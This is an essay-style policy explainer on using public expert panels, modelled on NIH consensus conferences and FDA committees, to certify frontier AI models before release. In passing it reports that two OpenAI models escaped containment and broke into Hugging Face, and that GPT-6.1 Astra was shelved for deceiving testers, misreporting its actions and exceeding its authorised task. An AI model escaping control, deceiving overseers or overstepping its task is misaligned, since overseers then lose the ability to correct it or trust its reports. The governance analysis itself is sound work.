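# Expert panels that certify AI systems as ready for public release

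## What a release panel is and the medical procedures it copies

A release panel is a group of people from several fields who hear evidence in public about one AI system, answer a fixed list of questions about it, and publish their answers with reasons. The main question is whether the system may be released to the public. The procedure comes from medicine. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began holding consensus conferences. At each one, a panel with no stake in a disputed treatment listened to experts for a day and a half, then wrote a statement on what the evidence supported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may go on sale, convenes related committees to review individual products.

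Release panels for AI remain an idea. A check of public sources in autumn 2026 found no AI panel that combines mixed membership, questions fixed in advance, evidence heard in public and a published finding on release. The check was limited and could have missed a small or private panel. At present, the developer normally decides whether to release a system.

### What counts as a release, and what a panel would certify

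A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its generality makes a panel's work harder. A drug has an intended use, whereas customers find their own uses for a frontier model, including harmful ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most AI risk standards date from the time of narrow systems, which did one job. They also judge the methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose systems to be immature.

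Release means making a system available outside its developer, whether to selected users, to the public through a service, or as weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. It often happens in steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations in an access programme got the model first, that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days, and that the strongest cybersecurity functions would stay with a small group of trusted testers. A panel deciding whether to release Astra would have faced a separate question for each of these three groups.

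OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment to the company's own staff, and external deployment. Release here means only external deployment, which leaves out some real danger. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A panel that meets before public release would have met too late to prevent this. OpenAI afterwards rebuilt its internal research systems to cut them off from the internet.

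An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, describes two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests with a warning threshold set in advance. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model or outside testers running laboratory studies. For its capability tests, OpenAI aims to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same conditions. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after launch. A panel that relies on these results may therefore underestimate the model's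 abilities.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must refuse release or add safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both levels refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

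Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use and blocking offenders, and restricting access. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, drawing on these safeguards and supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments: the model cannot do the dangerous thing, the controls around it would prevent harm if it could, or it is unlikely to try.

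Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing systems and sources. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. The company also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that the company announces it and stays more protective than the rival. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding what is already available everywhere protects nobody. But Stelling and colleagues argue that over many decisions, if several companies measure themselves against one another, standards can fall at all of them even though no single company adds much risk.

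Certification is a published finding that a named system, in a named configuration, meets stated conditions as of a stated date. The finding must name the configuration because the same weights pose a different risk with the misuse filter on than with it off. OpenAI may reopen its assessment when it lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or publishes the weights. The finding must also give the date because testing methods improve.

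The panel's finding is a judgement on whether the evidence as a whole is good enough for a particular release, given the model's test score, its safeguards and its users. This differs from a test result, an audit or a licence. A test result is a score, such as one showing that a model exploits software flaws well enough to pass the warning mark for High. An audit checks whether the developer ran the test properly and then followed its own rules for that level, so a developer with weak rules could easily pass. A licence is permission from an authority with legal power, and selling without one is illegal. Test results and audits go into the evidence file, the set of documents that the panel receives before it meets. The panel then gives its finding and its reasons in the consensus statement. The finding works like a licence only where a law or a contract gives it that force. The next section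 discusses how Executive Order 14409, a US presidential order, and the current proposals for outside vetting might affect this.

### The developer's own decision

After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how each company will identify and handle catastrophic risks. Laws have begun to rely on these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to supply a framework of their own.

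OpenAI's framework is a useful example because it is fairly exact about who does what. Its second version, from April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally and some systems for internal use. Each covered model goes through automated evaluations, and the results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can either conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive.

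If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. The group reads the report alongside the capability findings and a review of comparable models from other companies. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

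The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. The company decides whether outsiders take part. It promises to work with third-party testers if it considers deeper testing warranted and such testing is "available and feasible", and the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, redacting what it thinks necessary.

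OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal requirements. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had cyber capabilities at the Critical level, the highest on its scale. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards to match. On 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 3 September it launched Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Although the new safeguards may well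 have been good enough, the same company wrote the threshold, judged that the model met it, started rewriting the rules and decided to release the model, all but the first of these within about a month.

OpenAI then made the opposite decision about its next model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives the reasons, drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task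 without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off", and concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays Jain's statement to CNBC that the bar is "extremely high" for models that go to users.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence there is for leaving release decisions with developers. The product was nearly ready, and the company's annual developers' conference was the next day. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports the Journal's view that the case is rare. It also reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which were not identified. The standard the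 model had to meet is unclear too. For deception, the nearest one in the April 2025 framework is "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors", with no figure attached. Nobody outside the company can tell how far the model fell short, or whether a rival's launch that week would have changed the outcome. In its November post, OpenAI explained only that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards, and that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

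Other developers have mostly promised less. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. The median for governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" on important points such as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

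These figures measure what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But outsiders have to rely on written commitments, and the researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a means of holding it to account. A release panel is one possible way to provide that accountability.

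### The NIH consensus conference

NIH designed its procedure for medical questions on which strong evidence existed but doctors were not yet acting on it or were still arguing. Anyone from an NIH institute to a patients' advocacy group could suggest a topic. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* lists four criteria for accepting one. The topic had to matter for clinical practice and public health. It had to be controversial or unresolved in a way that discussion could clarify, or involve a gap between knowledge and practice. There had to be enough scientific evidence to answer the questions. The topic also had to concern several kinds of stakeholder. In addition to meeting these criteria, a topic needed an NIH institute, centre or office to agree to cosponsor the conference.

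The panel answered only five or six questions, which, according to NIH's *FAQs*, covered how well a treatment worked, what its risks were, how doctors should use it and what research should come next.

A research centre, one of a network under contract to another federal agency, carried out a systematic review, using a set method to find and appraise all the relevant studies. The panel members received the review about six weeks before the conference. They therefore all started from the same written record, which neither NIH staff nor advocates of the treatment had prepared.

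Each NIH panel had 12 to 16 members. None could work for the Department of Health and Human Services, of which NIH is part, or have a financial or career interest in the topic. NIH's rules were stricter than most conflict-of-interest rules because members could know the general subject but could not have published on the topic or taken a public position on it. Panels included practising and academic health professionals, statisticians, epidemiologists, trial researchers, people from outside medicine such as ethicists, economists and lawyers, and representatives of the public. NIH paid members' travel costs but did not pay them a fee.

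People who had published on the topic or had opinions about it came as speakers. A typical conference had about 21 speakers. Three presented the systematic review, and the other 18 were experts on the topic, often with strong views. When the experts were split into several camps, NIH made every effort to hear from all of them.

The meeting lasted two and a half days. For the first day and a half, speakers gave talks, and each session led into an open discussion among speakers, panel and audience. Anyone could attend for free or watch the webcast. The panel withdrew on the afternoon and evening of the second day to write a draft, then presented it to the audience on the third morning and took comments. It withdrew again, made any changes it wanted, and held a press briefing. The draft went online the same day, and the final text followed about six weeks later. In between, the panel could correct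 factual errors and tidy the wording but could not change the substance of its findings, so there was no quiet interval in which anyone could lobby for a different result.

NIH called the arrangement a "court model", with the panel as jury. A jury has authority because it has no interest in the outcome, and it can start out ignorant of the case because witnesses and documents supply the knowledge. NIH complained that at ordinary scientific meetings, the experts who make the recommendations often have a financial or career stake in them. Under the court model, these experts testify instead of deciding, so their knowledge is still available but their commitments do less harm. NIH also limited its own influence. The office that ran the conferences awarded no grants or contracts on the topics, the cosponsoring institutes had no contact with the panel that might influence it, and the programme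 accepted no money from outside government. The statement was the panel's own and did not count as NIH policy.

Panelists new to a subject may misjudge it, and they had one afternoon and evening to write the first draft. NIH tried to address these problems with the six weeks of reading and the comments on the third morning. The section on publishing covers what the statements achieved among doctors. NIH's rule of calling statements "historical" after five years belongs with the separate question of how long a finding stays valid.

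The programme ended in 2013. NIH's archived page *Consensus Development Program* gives that year for the formal retirement and counts over 160 statements since 1977. Slides from a September 2014 meeting of the American College of Epidemiology (2014) put the retirement in 2012, but 2013 is the safer date because the last entry in NIH's *Previous Conference Statements* is a conference on diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy, held on 4–6 March 2013. The dates may differ because the programme ended gradually. In January 2012 NIH merged the office that had long run the programme into its parent office and announced that it expected to hold conferences less often. Its list has at least three for 2010, one for 2011 and none for 2012.

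NIH said it ended the conferences because other organisations had taken over the work. Few organisations reviewed medical evidence in 1977, but by 2013 many did, including the US Preventive Services Task Force, the National Academies and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews. NIH replaced the conferences with a programme called Pathways to Prevention, which looks for gaps in research. An agency has good reason to describe the closure of its own programme favourably, so this account is not proof that the conferences still worked well at the end. But NIH did not blame the procedure, and it noted that many other countries had modelled programmes on it.

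### The FDA advisory committee

In its best-known role, an FDA advisory committee considers one product from one company, called the sponsor. The FDA has more than 30 such committees, made up of outside scientists and doctors. According to the FDA, each typically also has a consumer representative, an industry representative and, for some topics, a patient representative. Chance's *FDA Advisory Committees*, an account of the statistician's role, describes how a meeting works. Members receive briefing material well in advance, with the sponsor's and the FDA staff's analyses of the data. The public typically sees this material no more than two full business days before the meeting, a practice that the consumer group Public Citizen criticized in its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*. At an open hearing, anyone may address the committee when the chair calls on them. The committee then discusses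 the FDA's questions and usually votes on the record, though the industry representative must abstain. AgencyIQ's *What we heard at FDA's listening session on advisory committee processes* calls the voting questions generally predictable: whether the product is safe for its intended use, whether it is effective, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA generally follows the committee's advice but has no legal duty to do so. It also has considerable control over how often it asks for advice. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen publication, counted 38 committee meetings in 2024 and only 11 between January and 6 November 2025.

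### A single product before a jury

An NIH panel decided what doctors in general should think of a treatment, and no company's launch depended on when the panel issued its statement. An FDA committee judges whether one product is fit for sale, based on the evidence in that product's file. An AI release panel would have the FDA committee's task but would largely use NIH's methods.

| | NIH consensus conference | FDA advisory committee | AI release panel |
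|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A disputed medical practice | One sponsor's product | One named system in one configuration |
| Written evidence | Systematic review by an outside centre | Analyses by the sponsor and by FDA staff | An evidence file, much of it from the developer |
| Members | 12 to 16, with no stake and no public position on the topic | Outside experts in the field, with consumer, patient and industry representatives | Mixed, on the NIH pattern |
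| Result | A reasoned statement | Discussion and votes on set questions | A reasoned statement with a finding on release |
| Who acts on it | Doctors and the bodies that write guidelines | The FDA | The developer, unless a law or contract provides otherwise |

Although the FDA committee's task is the closer match, the main reason not to copy it outright is that it relies on the agency behind it. The committee can give short answers to set questions because the agency has its own reviewers, who have analysed the sponsor's data, and the legal power to refuse approval. Without the agency, a nine-to-four vote would lack both that analysis and any legal force. NIH designed its panel to produce a document whose only force was its reasoning, and a release panel without a regulator would be in the same position. NIH's court model also suits AI because many of the people who know a frontier model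 best work for its developer or a competitor, and they can take part as witnesses.

Parts of NIH's method will be hard to apply to AI. NIH required an adequate body of science before taking up a topic, but Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on frontier AI, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. An NIH panel could use years of published studies by many independent groups, while a release panel would rely on tests of a model that may be a few months old, many of them run by the company that wants to sell it. The release panel would have to make a narrower claim, closer to the FDA committee's, about whether the evidence on a particular system is sufficient for a particular use.

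Existing advisory bodies have parts of this design. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers set questions from a written file, but it consists of insiders and meets in private. In December 2025 the company announced a Frontier Risk Council. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) describes it as an advisory group that brings experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with OpenAI's teams. Its members have the outside knowledge that a panel needs, but their role is to help the developer, and NIH's rules kept its panels out of such close collaboration.

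The timetable may be the hardest part of the NIH procedure to copy. The procedure took about twelve and a half weeks from the day the panel received its evidence to the day the final text appeared, and the evidence review had to be finished before those weeks began. If a panel on the same schedule had received a file on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day of the launch, it would have announced its findings in the middle of October and published its final text at the end of November, by which time OpenAI had planned to release its next model.

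## Deciding what the panel's verdict can do

Anyone can convene a release panel and publish its finding, but the finding will affect a release only if someone has promised or is legally required to take it into account. The organisers should settle this first, because it determines how much evidence a developer will hand over and how long the developer will wait for an answer.

A panel's verdict can have one of four degrees of authority. From weakest to strongest, these are published advice, advice that whoever decides on the release must answer in writing, a condition set by a contract or by membership of an association, and a legal veto.

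### Four degrees of authority

Published advice needs the least preparation. A university, a foundation or a public agency could convene the panel, as NIH did, and the statement's influence would depend on how persuasive its reasoning was. The panel would not delay the release, since the developer could launch the model during the review. The developer could also ignore the statement or, worse, refuse to supply an evidence file, which would leave the panel with almost nothing to review if the model was unreleased. Published advice therefore suits a developer that already wants an outside opinion.

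A duty to answer the panel in writing would leave the final decision with the company but make it harder to disregard the panel quietly. Before release, the decider (at OpenAI, the chief executive) would have to publish a reply that addressed each of the panel's findings and gave reasons for rejecting any of them. A company's board could adopt this rule, a large customer could ask for it, or a legislature could impose it on all frontier developers without creating a new agency. Writing the reply would delay release by perhaps a week or two if the rule set a deadline. A developer could evade the duty by writing a reply so general that it would fit any decision, or by redacting the important part. The rule should therefore specify what a reply must contain and let the panel say publicly that a reply is inadequate. A company that adopted the rule voluntarily could also repeal it, and OpenAI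 was already rewriting its framework in the weeks before it released Astra.

Under a contract or membership rule, another organisation can withhold something the developer wants until the panel has reported. An industry association could suspend members that release a model without a favourable finding. A cloud company could refuse to host the model, or a government department could refuse to buy it. The parties decide how much delay to accept when they sign. A developer can avoid the condition by not joining, by leaving, or by selling to customers who don't ask for the finding. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also breach competition law, so an association of developers would probably want some form of government approval.

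Only a legislature can create a general legal veto. It could give that power to the panel itself, but would more likely give it to an agency and require the agency to consult the panel, as the FDA consults its committees. A veto delays release for the full length of the review, which is about twelve and a half weeks on NIH's timetable. A developer can't lawfully ignore a veto, but it can work around one by launching first in another country, keeping its most capable model for its own staff, or designing a model to fall just below the threshold that triggers review.

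Giving a panel more power doesn't necessarily improve its findings. If a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars, the company will send lawyers as well as scientists, and it may supply only the evidence it is legally required to. It might speak more freely to a panel that could only advise it. Panel members may also hesitate to refuse a model when their vote alone would keep it off the market.

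### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main arrangement for examining frontier models before release dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer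 than the partners do.

The order gives the government no power to stop a launch. Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May over concerns that it could weaken America's advantage in AI.

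The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

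The order also covers only cyber capabilities. The benchmarking process does not cover help a model might give with biological weapons, or the deceptive behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

For a release panel, the secrecy of the arrangement matters even more than its narrow scope. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline for the detailed framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the testing programme without saying which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. *Left-right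 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it.

Review began before the framework was finished. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two months in which the process ran informally, without published criteria or defined timelines. In that period, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and roughly 100 organisations received early access to frontier models for reasons that nobody has published. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks the companies probably complied because they judged that resisting would be worse for them. She does not document this, but what happened to Anthropic that June makes it plausible.

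### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued a directive suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It didn't need the new order to do this because it acted under export-control law, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days, while other accounts say 18. The Congressional Research Service describes the model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities" and suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

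The suspension shows that the US government can already block a frontier model, at least for a few weeks, without a law on AI releases. Developers invited to a voluntary review know this. Executive Order 14409 formally provides less than published advice, because the government doesn't publish its assessment. But the government has something close to a veto in practice, and developers can't predict when it might use it.

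The timing was also bad for customers, who were already using the product when it was suspended. De Mooy notes that businesses learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no defined route to reinstatement. A panel that reported before release would spare customers most such interruptions, though an authority would still need some power to act on dangers that appear later.

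### Proposals from the companies

Some leaders of AI developers have asked for more outside control than the order provides. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal agency with a legal veto over models. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. He stopped running Google's AI work in August, but according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy.

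The companies' joint plan is more modest than Amodei's agency. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as self-regulatory. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), whose title gives the body's planned name, reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. A search of news from November and early December found no report of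 a launch, but it could have missed one.

FINRA is a private body, but its power comes from law. A US broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Under a Standards Authority without government oversight, a member that disliked a finding could resign and release its model anyway, and no agency could correct the authority if it was too lenient with its founders. The authority could still have some effect if its founders got large customers, insurers or cloud companies to refuse to deal with non-members.

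SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which met Trump at the White House on 29 September, signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists four commitments: strong internal controls to monitor what the models can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

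Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

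These milestones let outsiders check a company's controls, but nobody outside the company gets a say over a release. The company hires the auditor, and the committee is part of its board. That could change if the accord gained legal force, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the administration was considering this. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

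Even without legal force, the accord could help a release panel. A board committee that reviews safety is a natural place to send a panel's findings, and the board could instruct the committee to respond to them in writing before each major release. That would give the panel the second degree of authority without any new law.

### Expert bodies with narrower powers

The European Union's AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a formal role in supervising general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then investigate, and under Article 93 it can ask the provider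 to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

The EU panel therefore issues alerts about particular models. It doesn't examine every model before release, so the absence of an alert doesn't mean that a model has passed a test. The Commission may also decide not to act on an alert. But the panel has one advantage over the authority that the American companies are planning: it advises a body with legal power over any provider that sells in the EU. A release panel could likewise send its finding to an authority that can act on it.

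US state laws offer another partial precedent. Under audit laws of the kind pursued in California and Illinois, an outside auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor has no authority to declare a model too dangerous to release if it passed every promised test, which is a judgment that a panel exists to make. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for a developer with large revenues, compared with the value of launching a month early.

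The clearest example of a contract that gives force to an expert finding concerns revenue and research rights rather than safety. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, announced new partnership terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

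OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but a slogan isn't a formal declaration under a contract, and it is unclear whether the clause is still in force. The agreement is useful mainly as a precedent, because two companies with opposed financial interests were willing to let outside experts settle a vague technical question. They had good reason to, since neither would have trusted the other to decide. But a release decision would mostly harm members of the public, who have no contract with the developer. Somebody has to bargain for them, which is one reason to involve the state.

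### The case for mandatory approval

The argument for requiring approval is that a developer earns the revenue from a launch, while much of the damage from a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people who never used the product. This gives even a conscientious company a reason to judge its own evidence generously. OpenAI resisted this temptation with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing obliges a developer to do so next time.

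Competition makes the problem worse. If one developer waits for a panel and its rivals don't, it loses customers and the public gets little protection. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage, and would also counter the gradual fall in standards that Stelling and colleagues warn of.

Another argument starts from June 2026, when the US government kept one company's model off the market and influenced the launch of another's. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades, but she objects that the present review depends on officials' discretion. A statute could replace that discretion with published thresholds, deadlines and a right of appeal. On this view, the government already exercises a veto, and Congress is choosing whether to set rules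 for it.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two proposals that Congress could work from. A House bill, H.R. 6356, would make evaluation before deployment mandatory for certain models. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, assessment and security testing. A testing requirement is weaker than an approval requirement, but it would ensure that a panel had test results to review.

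### Objections and replies

Critics of the current federal review object most often to its secret criteria, and mandatory approval would make that secrecy more harmful. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accept that some parts may need to stay confidential, but they want the review's standards, requirements and structure made public. A company that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

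De Mooy replies that governments can publish a threshold while keeping their methods secret. For decades, export-control rules stated the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the EU uses 10²⁵. Developers know this figure before they start training, but it is a poor measure of danger. More efficient training produces the same ability with less computation, and inexpensive further training can change what a model can do. De Mooy would therefore use a number only to select models for review, and would judge the risk with capability tests.

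That answers most of the objection. Anyone can check a key length, but evaluators have to test whether a model can break into well-defended systems, and publishing the test could help developers train their models to pass it or help attackers find targets. An approval system could publish the capabilities that matter, the standard of evidence and the reasons for each decision, but would probably have to keep some of the test material private.

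Requiring approval may also favour companies that are already large. Gold reports that the White House previewed its framework with a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays the coalition's argument that this entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the framework. Publishing it would remove this advantage but not the fixed cost of a review, which is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would exempt nearly all small developers, and public funding for the panel would help the few that remained. A small company that reached the frontier would still suffer more from a three-month wait than a rival with other products to sell.

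Any approval body risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk is especially high in frontier AI because a few companies hold so much of the expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate concern, that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake because its director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

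This proposal deals better with the developers' influence than with the government's. The research centres have long-standing relationships with the agencies whose standards they would assess, and might be reluctant to embarrass those agencies. A panel with mixed membership would add people with no ties to the developers or the government. Public hearings and written reasons make capture easier to notice, though they can't prevent it.

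Delay is a real drawback of review, and it seems to have been Trump's main reason for rejecting the 90-day draft. A 90-day review would take about as long as the NIH procedure, which is too slow for OpenAI's planned pace of releases. Starting earlier would shorten the delay considerably, because a panel could read most of a file while the developer was still completing it. OpenAI, for example, was already running expanded safety tests on Astra in August. A shorter review for successors that differ little from a certified model would also help.

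To guard more firmly against delay, De Mooy suggests a time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This protects developers if the agency fails to decide, but a developer could deliberately deliver evidence late and wait for the deadline to pass. The law should therefore start the clock only when the evidence file is complete, and pause it while the panel is waiting for an answer from the developer. The deadline could also trigger limited access instead of full release, so that neither side gains much by stalling.

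Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest problem for approval. A US agency can't stop a Chinese company from launching a model in China, and no agency can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a comparable foreign model is free to download, refusing to approve an American one protects the public less and hurts the American company more.

A country can regulate what companies sell within its borders, wherever they are based, as the EU does under its AI Act. It can also stop its own agencies and regulated industries from using an unapproved model. But it cannot control model weights on the open internet, so the decision before release matters more for any developer the law does cover, because a mistake cannot be corrected later. A panel would have to account for foreign models outside the law's reach when it estimates marginal risk.

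International agreement could narrow the gap, but it is limited so far. Six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, support the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promise to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. The National reports that the UK wants to use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to form a coalition of willing countries to regulate AI.

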